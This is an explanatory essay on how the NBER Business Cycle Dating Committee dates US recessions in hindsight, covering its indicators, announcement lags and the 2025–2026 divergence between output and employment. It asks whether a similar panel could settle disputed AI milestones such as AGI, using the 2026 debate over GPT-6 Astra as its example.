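# The NBER Business Cycle Dating Committee as a model for dating AI milestones in hindsight

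## What does the committee do, and why might AI forecasting need one?

The Business Cycle Dating Committee is a group of economists who decide, in hindsight, the months in which each US recession began and ended. It is part of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization. The committee waits until the statistics leave little doubt, then announces a month that is already well in the past. It does not forecast recessions or try to identify them as they start. The US government publishes no recession dates of its own, and the press, policymakers and researchers mostly use the committee's.

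Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have no comparable body. They give years and probabilities for when machines will match people at most kinds of work, or when AI will change the economy as much as industrialization did. It is much less clear who would decide that such a milestone had been reached, and in September 2026 people who knew the field well already disagreed about whether one had. A committee like the NBER's is one possible remedy. Whether it would work depends on how the NBER committee does its job and on how closely the arrival of a technology resembles a turning point in the business cycle.

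### Peaks, troughs and the recession of 2020

The committee keeps a chronology of peaks and troughs, which economists call turning points. A peak is the month in which economic activity is highest before a recession, and a trough is the month in which it is lowest before recovery. A recession runs from a peak to the next trough, and an expansion runs from a trough to the next peak. No single instrument measures economic activity, so the committee infers it from several indicators, which are regularly published series such as payroll employment, industrial production and inflation-adjusted personal income.

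The most recent recession in the chronology had its peak in February 2020 and its trough in April 2020. Under the convention in the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a recession's first month is the one after the peak, and its last is the month of the trough. This recession therefore lasted two months, March and April, and the expansion began in May. It is the shortest recession in the NBER's table of cycles, which goes back to a trough in December 1854 and lists 34 recessions. Those since 1945 have lasted about ten months on average. The expansion that ended in February 2020 had run for 128 months, longer than any other in the table.

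The committee announced the February peak on June 8, 2020. By then the recession was over, though the committee did not announce the April trough until July 19, 2021. The announcement lag, the time between a turning point and the announcement of its date, was four months for the peak and fifteen for the trough.

"Recession" and "expansion" describe the direction of economic activity, but people often take them to describe its level. The expansion that followed the trough of June 2009 was almost five years old before payroll employment passed its previous peak in May 2014. Someone who lost a job in 2008 and was still looking in 2011 might well have called 2011 a recession, but the committee counts it as part of the expansion.

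### The dates came before the committee

The NBER was founded in 1920. Its first research director, Wesley Mitchell, needed a common set of dates to compare how prices, inventories, construction and many other series moved as business rose and fell. In *NBER Business Cycle Dating*, Romer and Romer (2019) trace the first publication of these dates to an unsigned article in the NBER's News-Bulletin of March 1, 1929. A book published the same year gave essentially the same chronology, but its dates differed by a month because it listed the highs and lows, while the article listed the first month of each recession and revival. The two lists agree under the convention that a recession begins the month after the peak. In 1946 Mitchell and a colleague, Arthur Burns, wrote that most of the early dates had been fixed "in something of a hurry".

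The NBER's dates gained a kind of official standing in October 1961, when the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, began printing them in a new monthly publication on business cycles. The NBER says the department included the dates without endorsing them, while Romer and Romer, who were both committee members when they wrote, think the publication treated the dates as essentially official. Researchers were already using them widely by then.

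The NBER's president, Martin Feldstein, created the committee in its present form in 1978. Before that, NBER researchers set the dates and published them in the organization's books and articles, with no formal announcement. Since then the committee has issued a statement for each turning point. The chronology had been in print for almost half a century before any committee took charge of it, whereas a new body for AI would have to start with members and a procedure but no dates that anyone had yet found useful.

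### Who settles a question about AI?

A forecasting question needs a resolution, which is an official answer of yes, no or a date. This is often easy. Anyone can settle a question about next month's unemployment rate by looking up the figure when the government publishes it. Questions about the AI milestones that interest people most are harder to settle, and three of these milestones recur throughout the debate. Transformative AI is AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Full automation of labor is the point at which machines can do, or in stricter versions actually do, every human job better and more cheaply than people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, although definitions differ in important ways.

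On September 3, 2026, the AI company OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and that people might come to see Astra as its arrival (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). But he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in an agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said outright that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society,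 2026) pointed out that neither executive named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

ARC Prize, an organization that builds tests of machine intelligence, was more reserved about the same model. Its test ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the goal as well as reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the testers used OpenAI's method of preserving its hidden reasoning between steps. With that method, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can,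 and games with fixed rules and closed goals are too narrow to establish that.

Individual researchers disagreed even more. Two weeks after the release, Musser spoke to several of them for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with language models, and said so in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, had been using Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he could not do himself. He thought it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn.

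The disagreement is about what AGI means, not about Astra's test scores. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, likewise uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. ARC Prize and Bach care about how efficiently a system learns, and Agüera y Arcas about how wide a range of things one can ask of it. A system could meet one of these standards and fail another, so further testing of Astra would do little to settle the disagreement.

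A sharper definition of a milestone shortens the argument over when it was reached, but someone still has to judge the borderline years. Ajeya Cotra proposed a more concrete milestone early in 2026 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, after a similar dispute over an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. One commentator had claimed that the model met OpenAI's definition of AGI, and Cotra replied that it could not, for example, run a vending machine at a profit. Cotra's milestone was a population of AI systems and machines that could maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died. This is a far clearer target than AGI, but Cotra still expects an ambiguous period in which people do odd tasks in chip and power production and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

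Another approach is to resolve the question by a public statement. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether any national government would publicly declare, by July 31, 2026, that AGI had been achieved within its country. The rules excluded offhand remarks such as "this is practically AGI", statements by officials in a personal capacity, and acknowledgments that another country had achieved AGI. Almost anyone could resolve a question with rules like these, but the answer would depend on what governments announce, and a government might declare AGI early for prestige or stay quiet for security reasons.

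### A panel as judge

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to the NBER's arrangement. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. Panelists answered the survey for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) between April 20 and May 11, some months before Astra's release. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor.

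The forecasters gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, rather than predicting when a system would pass these tests. They also gave the year in which they expected this agreement if it happened. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. If the agreement happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

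The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that the panel will eventually agree AGI has arrived. They give that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40%. This calculation is rough because both figures are medians across many people. The year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not must therefore be somewhat later than 2050.

Another survey question comes close to covering transformative AI. Panelists rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, the level of the rise of humans. Together, these imply a roughly one-in-three chance that AI's impact will at least match agriculture's. Superforecasters' estimates were slightly lower. The question will be difficult to resolve because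 nobody in 2040 will be able to look up AI's level on this scale.

The same panelists also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI model could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median forecasts were between three and four hours. This question, by contrast, can be settled without a committee, because METR publishes estimates of this quantity. On May 8, while the survey was still open, it reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

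### Whether it happened, and when

A dating body decides whether an event happened and when. The NBER says both decisions contribute to its delays. The committee waits until there is no doubt that a peak or trough exists. It also allows time for data revisions, which correct published statistics as fuller information comes in, so that it can assign the right month.

The committee can find it hard to decide whether a downturn counts as a recession, or to decide when it began or ended. In 2020 it was unclear whether the downturn counted, because the NBER's traditional definition requires a decline that lasts more than a few months. The committee decided that the fall was so deep and widespread that it qualified even if it proved brief. Dating the peak was easier, because payroll employment and real personal income (less government transfers) both peaked in February. At the end of the 2007–2009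 recession, the indicators turned at different times. Payroll employment reached its low eight months after June 2009, which the committee chose as the trough based on other indicators.

Deciding whether AGI exists is separate from deciding when it arrived. Brockman and Agüera y Arcas agree that AGI exists, but they date its arrival years apart. Goertzel and Bach reject the claim that it has arrived, so for them there is no date to discuss. A vote on whether AGI exists would leave the date open.

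The Forecasting Research Institute's question asks for the year in which a majority comes to agree that AGI exists, which may be well after a qualifying system first existed. A panel that agreed in 2050 might believe that AGI had existed since 2045, but the question gives it no way to say so. By the same rule, the 2020 recession would have begun in June, when the NBER's committee announced it, two months after the recession had ended. The committee avoids this problem by also assigning the earlier date on which the recession began.

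Some delay in dating a business cycle is unavoidable. A month is a peak only if activity falls afterwards, so even perfect statistics could not identify it at the time. Most AI milestones are reached when a quantity first passes a fixed threshold, so in principle an observer with good enough measurements could recognize one immediately. Those measurements are mostly missing, however. The institute's definition contains exact numbers, but no statistical agency publishes the share of each occupation's tasks on which a commercial AI system beats the 90th-percentile professional. A committee for AI would have to wait mainly for evidence of what systems could do at a given date, and for enough agreement on where the threshold lies.

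## How does the committee decide that a recession happened, and in which month?

The committee defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The NBER treats depth (the size of the decline), diffusion (how much of the economy it reaches) and duration (how long it lasts) as three separate criteria. A downturn must meet each criterion to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another. The committee could therefore count the 2020 downturn as a recession even though it lasted only two months.

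The NBER sets no numerical threshold for any of its criteria, such as a minimum fall in output or a minimum share of industries. The committee instead compares each downturn with the average of earlier ones. Burns and Mitchell were a little stricter in *Measuring Business Cycles*, the 1946 book that set out the NBER's method. They counted a rise and fall in a series as a cycle only if it lasted at least 15 months from peak to peak or from trough to trough, and was at least as large as the smallest movement they already classed as a cycle with confidence. Romer and Romer find the modern definition somewhat vaguer than the 1946 one about what makes a decline significant.

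The committee decides whether a recession happened before it decides when it began. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008), the committee waits until activity has fallen so far that the decline would count as a recession even if activity started rising again immediately. It then looks back for the month in which the decline began. The committee later dated the next peak to December 2007, the month before the NBER published this explanation.

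### The monthly indicators

Six monthly indicators supply most of the evidence, though the committee is free to use others. "Real" means adjusted for changes in prices.

| Indicator | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm payroll employment | Filled jobs, from a large survey of employers | Covers only the pay period that includes the 12th of the month |
| Employment in the household survey | People with jobs, from a survey of households | Noisier than the payroll figures |
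| Real personal income less transfers | People's income, minus government payments such as pensions | Defines income differently from the national accounts |
| Real personal consumption expenditures | Spending by consumers | Usually falls little in a recession |
| Real manufacturing and trade sales | Goods sold by manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers | Omits services and includes imported goods |
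| Industrial production | Output of factories, mines and utilities | Omits services and government |

Personal income is on the list because it approximates output. Whatever the economy produces and sells becomes somebody's income, so income minus transfers should move roughly with production, and it is available every month. Converting it to real terms takes some improvisation. The price index that the committee wanted for this purpose in 2008 existed only for whole quarters, so the committee filled in the months itself. If P(q) is the index for quarter q, the three months of the quarter receive these values:

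- first month: ⅓ P(q−1) + ⅔ P(q)
- second month: P(q)
- third month: ⅔ P(q) + ⅓ P(q+1)

The committee also chooses a peak quarter and a trough quarter, separately from the months. For these it relies mainly on gross domestic product (GDP) and gross domestic income (GDI), which are estimated quarterly but not monthly. GDP adds up spending on what the economy produces, and GDI adds up the incomes earned in producing it. The two totals should be equal, but they differ because statisticians build them from different data. Economists call the gap the statistical discrepancy. The committee gives GDP and GDI equal weight, although the press reports mostly on GDP.

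### Why two falling quarters are not enough

The committee rejects the definition of a recession that newspapers often use, two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP, although most recessions in its chronology meet it. The definition sets no minimum depth, so two tiny declines would qualify. It also leaves out GDI and every monthly series, and it cannot date a recession to a particular month.

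The two-quarter rule can also give different answers as GDP figures are revised, as it did for the recession of 2001. The committee announced in November 2001 that activity had peaked that March. Until July 2002, official figures showed output falling in only one quarter of 2001, the third. On July 31, 2002, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, published revised figures in which output fell in each of the first three quarters. As the committee's members explain in a memo with later additions, Hall, Feldstein and colleagues (2003), someone following the rule could not have declared a recession until August 2002. By July 2008, further revisions showed growth in the second quarter of 2001 again, leaving declines only in the first and third quarters, so 2001 would no longer have counted as a recession under the rule.

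People who recommend the two-quarter rule often also complain that the committee is slow. Frankel (2008), a committee member, pointed out in *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim Recession* that these criticisms conflict. When the committee announced a recession on December 1, 2008, GDP had not yet fallen for two consecutive quarters, so the rule would have required a longer wait. The committee had also acted ahead of the output figures in June 1980, when it announced that economic activity had peaked in January. Real gross national product, then the standard measure of output, had reached a record high in the first quarter, but the monthly series were falling so widely that the committee saw no need to wait for the second-quarter figure.

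### One recession or two

Economic activity reached a trough in July 1980, rose for a year, and peaked again in July 1981. Commentators call this pattern a double-dip recession, but the NBER has no such category, so the committee had to treat the two declines either as separate recessions or as parts of one long one. In such cases it considers how long and how strong the recovery between the declines was. It applied no formula, but judged that the main indicators had recovered enough in late 1980 and early 1981 to count two recessions.

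In July 2003, the committee applied the same reasoning to a possible future downturn when it announced that the 2001 recession had ended in November 2001. Real GDP was by then 3.3% above its pre-recession peak, and the committee concluded that any new downturn would be a separate recession. The timing of an announcement matters because calling a trough too early would make the committee record one recession as two.

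### Choosing the month

Burns and Mitchell worked out rules for finding the turning points of a single series. They removed seasonal swings but left the long-run trend in, because they wanted to find actual declines. If a series had one obvious high, they called that month the peak. If it had several highs, they usually took the latest, provided the series had not fallen significantly in between. If the series flattened out near the top, they took the last month of the flat stretch. Romer and Romer infer that Burns and Mitchell thought of the peak as the moment just before a rapid fall.

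Dating the economy as a whole took more judgment, because individual series turned at different times. Burns and Mitchell warned against simply choosing the month around which most individual peaks clustered. Bankruptcies and unemployment rise when business declines, so the dater must first invert those series. A series that usually turns with the others deserves more weight than an erratic one. Some series regularly turn early or late, and the dater has to allow for that.

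The committee still works in much this way. It finds the highs and lows of each indicator and compares them without giving any indicator a fixed weight.

### December 2007, indicator by indicator

The committee met by conference call on November 28, 2008, and announced its decision three days later. The NBER's *Determination of the December 2007 Peak in Economic Activity* records how each indicator had moved, based on the figures available at the time.

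| Indicator | Highest point | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | December 2007 | Fell every month |
| Household-survey employment | November 2007 | Fell, rose briefly in April 2008, then fell every month |
| Real personal income less transfers | December 2007 | Zigzagged just below the peak until June 2008, then mostly fell |
| Industrial production | January 2008 | Fell until May, rose slightly, then dropped; in October it was 4.7% below the peak |
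| Real manufacturing and trade sales | June 2008 | Turned down from a well-defined peak |
| Real GDI (quarterly) | Third quarter of 2007 | Fell for two quarters, rose slightly, then fell again |
| Real GDP (quarterly) | Second quarter of 2008 | Fell slightly in the third quarter |

The committee had little trouble deciding that this was a recession. Every kind of evidence except GDP supported that conclusion, and several indicators had dropped sharply in the latest months. GDP was ambiguous because it had dipped at the end of 2007, risen for two quarters, and dipped again.

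The month was harder to determine because the indicators peaked as much as three quarters apart. Production was nearly flat from about September 2007 to about June 2008. Frankel noted that the midpoint between the peaks of the two quarterly output measures was midnight on New Year's Eve, but he thought little of averaging as a method. But employment unmistakably peaked in December, as did Frankel's favorite indicator, total hours worked. Personal income peaked in the same month. The committee therefore chose December 2007.

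Burns and Mitchell's rule for flat stretches, applied to production alone, selects the last month of the plateau, which was around June 2008. The committee also looked at a consultancy's monthly estimates of GDP, which were highest in that month too. The start date of the recession therefore depended on how much weight the committee gave to jobs, and could have been about half a year later.

Some readers suspected that the committee had begun to date recessions by employment. They had reason to, because in January 2008 the NBER had described real GDP as the single best measure of activity, while the December memo named both production and employment as the primary measures. The committee denied this. It said that employment had given a clear signal while output had given a mixed one, and that its dates for the previous two recessions had differed from the turning points in employment.

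When a peak falls in the last month of a quarter, NBER practice lets the committee place the quarterly peak in either that quarter or the next one. For the December 2007 peak, the committee chose the fourth quarter because payroll employment and GDI were both lower in the first quarter of 2008, and GDP was only slightly higher.

### When the weights were different

The committee says it does not date troughs by employment alone, and the best evidence is the trough of November 2001. When the committee announced that date in July 2003, employment had not begun to recover, and it did not reach its low until 21 months after the trough. In September 2003, payrolls were still 2.7 million below their February 2001 peak and almost a million below their level at the end of the recession.

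Output began to recover much earlier than employment. In the figures of the time, GDP fell through the first three quarters of 2001 and grew from then on. In the figures available in October 2003, manufacturing and trade sales were lowest in September 2001, real personal income less transfers in October, and industrial production in December. The committee chose November, which is within this range, although none of these series was lowest in that month. It based the date on output and attributed the lack of jobs to productivity, since firms were producing more with fewer workers.

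Hall and colleagues conceded that other definitions of a recession were defensible. A recession could be defined as a period when the share of the economy's workers and equipment in use is falling, which would make unemployment a critical guide. It could also be defined as a period when the amount of labor and equipment in use is falling, which would make employment critical. Under either definition, they wrote, the 2001 recession might have lasted far longer than eight months and might not have ended even by late 2003. They kept the existing approach because switching would have made the 2001 dates inconsistent with all the earlier ones.

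In 2020 the committee gave weight to two indicators that it normally discounts. The first was monthly consumer spending, which usually accounts for only a small part of the fall in GDP during a recession but accounted for a very large part in early 2020. The second was weekly claims for unemployment insurance, which the committee had declined to use in 2008 because they are so noisy. The employment surveys for March 2020 covered the period around the 12th, just before the collapse, so the record numbers of claims in the weeks ending March 21 and March 28 were evidence of job losses that the surveys had missed.

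Because of the same collapse, the peak month fell outside the peak quarter. The committee put the monthly peak in February 2020 but the quarterly peak in the fourth quarter of 2019. Activity fell so steeply in March that GDP was lower in the first quarter of 2020 than in the quarter before.

Judging case by case let the committee use whichever evidence was most informative, but it means nobody can derive its dates from a published rule. An observer who inferred from the 2001 trough that output matters more than employment would have misjudged the 2007 peak, and ignoring jobless claims because of the 2007 decision would have meant missing part of the evidence in 2020.

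### A century of changing evidence

The definition of a recession has changed little since the 1920s, but the evidence used to date one has changed almost completely. Wesley Mitchell first planned to date cycles from *Business Annals*, a 1926 compilation by Willard Thorp of contemporary accounts of business conditions. He found these accounts too rough on their own and added statistical indexes. He did not specify which, but Romer and Romer think he most likely used one compiled by the telephone company AT&T and one based on bank clearings. Both measured deviations from a trend. If an economy that normally grows by 3% a year slows to 1%, activity is still rising, but it is already falling relative to trend. Detrended series therefore tend to place peaks earlier and troughs later. Romer and Romer argue that the NBER should either revise the dates before the Great Depression or present them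 as a separate series.

By 1936 Burns and Mitchell had a list of forty series for dating the Depression. It included industrial production, pig iron, freight-car loadings, bank payments outside New York, imports and business failures. Many series on this and later lists were nominal, meaning they were in current dollars and rose with prices as well as activity. Burns and Mitchell would have been open to using nominal gross national product as their only measure if good monthly or quarterly estimates had existed.

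Inflation made it hard to defend the use of nominal series, which are not adjusted for rising prices. In an article on the 1969–1970 downturn, the NBER economist Solomon Fabricant argued that rising prices could hide a real decline, and he used only inflation-adjusted series to show that a recession had begun in 1969. The shift to these real series was gradual. For the 1973–1975 recession, two NBER researchers presented nineteen series, of which seven were still nominal, but they gave decisive weight to the real series wherever the two kinds disagreed.

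Unemployment, like the nominal series, fell out of use. NBER researchers relied heavily on it after the Second World War, but in 1975 the Commerce Department reclassified it in its monthly publication on business cycles as a lagging indicator, one that turns after the economy does. After the trough of March 1991, for example, unemployment rose for another 15 months. It can also start rising before a peak, when the economy is still growing but too slowly to employ everyone who wants work. Since 1978 the committee has relied only on real series, and it now favors those that cover a large part of the economy.

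Fabricant had also questioned the definition itself. He was attracted to defining a recession by rising slack, the gap between what the economy produces and what it could produce. Romer and Romer made a similar proposal in 2019 because they expected slowdowns and fluctuations in normal growth to become more important in advanced economies. If normal growth is very slow, a small disturbance can make activity fall without leaving many more workers idle. A definition based on falling activity doesn't distinguish that kind of fall from one that greatly increases slack.

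### Growing output and stalled employment, 2025–2026

That problem arose in practice in 2025, when US output kept growing, though unevenly, while employment nearly stopped growing. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts annualized GDP growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Job growth fell from an average of 166,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 17,000 after the middle of 2025, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Monetary Policy in a Slow (to No) Growth Labor Market*.

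In December 2025, the economist Menzie Chinn asked in Econbrowser's *Recession with Decreasing Employment and Increasing GDP?* whether the NBER would ever declare a recession while GDP was rising. Chinn looked for precedents in earlier recessions. During the 2001 recession, employment fell for three consecutive quarters, but GDP fell in only one quarter after the peak quarter. In 2008, payroll employment fell from January onward, while monthly estimates of GDP fell in February and then not again until July. Among the monthly indicators, the committee gives the most weight to employment and personal income, so Chinn thought the country could well be in a recession already, and that nobody would know for a long time.

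These precedents only partly support the possibility. Output was flat or falling during part of both recessions, and in 2008 it then fell steeply. The closest match for rising output and shrinking employment is late 2001 to 2003, which the committee called an expansion.

Chinn continued to track the committee's indicators through 2026. Early that year he reported that employment and output were still diverging. On November 6, he noted in Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) that all three measures of employment were rising again, unlike in the first half of the year, but more slowly than output. Revisions later that month showed that industrial production since January 2025 was about 1.4 percentage points weaker than first reported, which brought it closer to employment. But GDP growth was revised up, and Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) concluded that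 the gap between output and the labor market remained.

The latest output figures are strong. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualized third-quarter growth at 4.3% for real GDP, up from 3.4% in the first estimate a month earlier, and at 4.4% for real GDI. Because the two measures grew at nearly the same rate, the statistical discrepancy between them, which complicated the dating of the 2007 peak, does not help explain the gap.

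The December 4 jobs report was weak by comparison. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the previous two months. But unemployment fell to 4.0%, because the labor force, the number of people working or looking for work, shrank by 178,000. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" and thought the country was close to full employment, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and saw an economy in which firms neither hire nor fire.

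The job loss in November 2026 was tiny, and Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reported an average gain of 71,000 jobs a month that year. These figures show no deep or lasting fall in employment so far, let alone one that has spread to output. If there was a recession, late 2025 is a better candidate than late 2026.

The definitions that Hall and colleagues discussed in 2003 would now give different answers. The economy is expanding if measured by output. If measured by the number of people at work, it nearly stalled in 2025 and has grown slowly since. If measured by the share of available workers in use, it worsened in 2025, when unemployment rose from 4% to about 4.5%, and improved in 2026 as unemployment came back down.

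### Too few workers, or too few jobs?

Much of the stall may come from a shortage of new workers. The United States used to need about 100,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady, a number economists call the break-even rate. Baby boomers retiring had been lowering that rate for years, and then a collapse in immigration lowered it further. AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026) estimates that more people left the country than entered it in 2025, and projects a further net loss of 340,000 to 890,000 people in 2026.

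Federal Reserve staff economists Murray and Vidangos (2026) concluded in *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* that the break-even rate was close to zero. At that rate, payrolls are almost as likely to fall as to rise in any month, even when nothing is wrong, and potential output can grow only through productivity. In a passage quoted in Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026), they wrote that monthly losses of as many as 100,000 jobs would not be unusual in 2026. A month of falling employment is therefore much weaker evidence of a recession than it was in 2007.

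The break-even rate, the job growth needed to keep unemployment steady, is uncertain because nobody measures immigration well. Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, collected estimates ranging from slightly below zero to 77,000 jobs a month. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month over the three months to November, which is above most of these estimates but below the highest.

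The falling unemployment rate fits a shortage of workers better than a shortage of jobs, but it isn't conclusive, because the rate also falls when people give up looking for work. A better check is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, which leaves out most retirees and is less sensitive to the size of the population. In March 2026 it was 80.7%, the same as its 2024 average, according to Employ America's *estimating implied breakeven nonfarm payroll growth using the household survey*. If employers as a whole had been turning workers away, that share should have dropped.

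AI is a competing or additional explanation. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would have produced. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) relates the report's finding that employers were failing to hire people rather than laying them off. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while across the broader economy it had barely changed.

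Slower population growth cannot easily explain that split between white-collar and other work. But according to the report, higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring may also have contributed to the white-collar decline. The decline also began two years before the general stall in job growth and is much smaller. A loss of 700,000 jobs since April 2023 is fewer than 20,000 a month, whereas total job growth slowed by about 150,000 a month. AI's full effect could be larger, because this count leaves out white-collar jobs that would otherwise have been created.

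AI also affects output. Investment was the main reason GDP growth accelerated in the third quarter of 2026, and Rainey credits heavy investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. Some of the gap between output and employment may therefore come from building AI systems rather than using them in place of workers.

The committee dates changes in activity, whatever their causes, so it does not have to choose between these explanations. If AI raised output for years while employment shrank, the precedent of 2001–2003 suggests the committee would record those years as an expansion.

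## How long does it wait, and does it ever change a date?

Since 1980 the committee has announced six peaks and six troughs. The quickest announcement came four months after the turning point, and the slowest came 21 months after.

| Recession, from peak to trough | Lag in announcing the peak | Lag in announcing the trough |
|---|---|---|
| January to July 1980 | 5 months (June 3, 1980) | 12 months (July 8, 1981) |
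| July 1981 to November 1982 | 6 months (January 6, 1982) | 8 months (July 8, 1983) |
| July 1990 to March 1991 | 9 months (April 25, 1991) | 21 months (December 22, 1992) |
| March to November 2001 | 8 months (November 26, 2001) | 20 months (July 17, 2003) |
| December 2007 to June 2009 | 12 months (December 1, 2008) | 15 months (September 20, 2010) |
| February to April 2020 | 4 months (June 8, 2020) | 15 months (July 19, 2021) |

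The committee has announced peaks an average of 7.3 months after they occurred and troughs an average of 15.2 months after, according to the NBER's list. Four of the twelve lags fall outside the 6 to 18 months that Hall and colleagues told readers to expect.

Seven months is a long time compared with the length of US recessions. The recessions that followed the peaks of July 1990 and February 2020 ended before the committee announced their start. It announced the March 2001 peak in November 2001, the month it later chose as the trough. It announced the start of the short 1980–1981 expansion on July 8, 1981, and July 1981 turned out to be the expansion's last month.

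The committee waits longer to date troughs than peaks, partly because economies recover more slowly than they decline. Romer and Romer observe that since the Second World War, US unemployment has risen in short, fast bursts and then fallen gradually, never as fast as it rose. A steep fall in activity soon becomes large enough to count as a recession, but when the recovery is slow, the committee needs more time to be sure that another fall would be a new recession.

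The indicators also tend to disagree more in a recovery. The two longest waits followed the troughs of 1991 and 2001, when employment turned up long after output did. In the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 17, 2003* (2003), the committee gave the behavior of employment as the main reason the 2001 trough was so difficult to date. It had wanted GDP to be well above its pre-recession peak, and it had checked that its choice was consistent with the NBER's earlier ones. It found that the postwar turning points in GDP were never far from the NBER's dates, while those in employment were ten months or more away from the 1973 peak and the 1991 trough. Without the two longest waits, the average lag for troughs would still be 12.5 months, so the disagreement between employment and output explains only part of the difference.

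### What the committee is waiting for

The committee wants to be sure the economy has turned before it dates a peak or trough. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee names a trough only once activity has recovered enough that a new decline, even an immediate one, would count as a separate recession. It applies the same test in reverse to peaks.

The committee also waits for better data, because government statisticians publish their first estimates before all the information is in and extrapolate to fill the gaps. The Richmond Fed notes that later revisions can be large enough to change the conclusions people draw from the data.

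It can be clear that a recession has begun well before it is clear which month it began. By late 2008 hardly anyone doubted that the country was in a recession, and Time's *It's a recession! Finally! A real recession!* attributed the delay to choosing a starting date. The committee also couldn't have waited for every figure to be final. Frankel, writing for the Belfer Center, recalled that official GDP was then still higher in the first two quarters of 2008 than in the last quarter of 2007. The Commerce Department didn't make the crucial revision until a year and a half later. At some point the committee has to judge that later revisions probably won't change the date.

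### The trough it declined to name

On April 8, 2010, the committee met to consider whether the recession that began after December 2007 had ended. Most indicators had turned up, and many people expected it to choose a month in the previous summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Premature' to say recession has ended, economists' committee says*. The committee decided that naming a trough would be premature because many of the figures were preliminary and it does not use forecasts in place of missing data (NBER, *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement April 12, 2010*, 2010). It had also waited in April 2003. Hall, Feldstein and colleagues (2003) wrote in *The NBER's Business-Cycle Dating Procedure* that they needed more time because output was growing but employment was not.

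Five months later, the committee chose June 2009 as the trough. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement September 20, 2010* (2010) put the recession at 18 months, the longest since the Second World War. The speculation in April had been about right, so waiting seems to have made the committee more certain without changing the answer much. But if the committee had announced a trough in April and activity had slumped again in mid-2010, it would have had to either withdraw the date or count two recessions where there may have been only one.

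Frankel wrote in the Belfer Center's *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim End of Recession* that critics tease the committee for announcing turning points too late or too early, and that occasionally one person makes both complaints. Elsewhere, Frankel described the committee's priority as "not to be the fastest, but to be definitive".

### What the wait cost in 2008

The country was in recession for eleven months of 2008 before the committee declared it, and in the meantime people argued about whether there was one. Econbrowser (2008) later collected its readers' comments from that March. One expected growth later in the year to be "positive, if not strong". Another pointed out that a monthly estimate of GDP had just reached a record high, and suspected some academic economists of rooting for a recession. An early ruling might have settled the argument, but the committee would have had to base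 it on only a few months of slightly falling employment.

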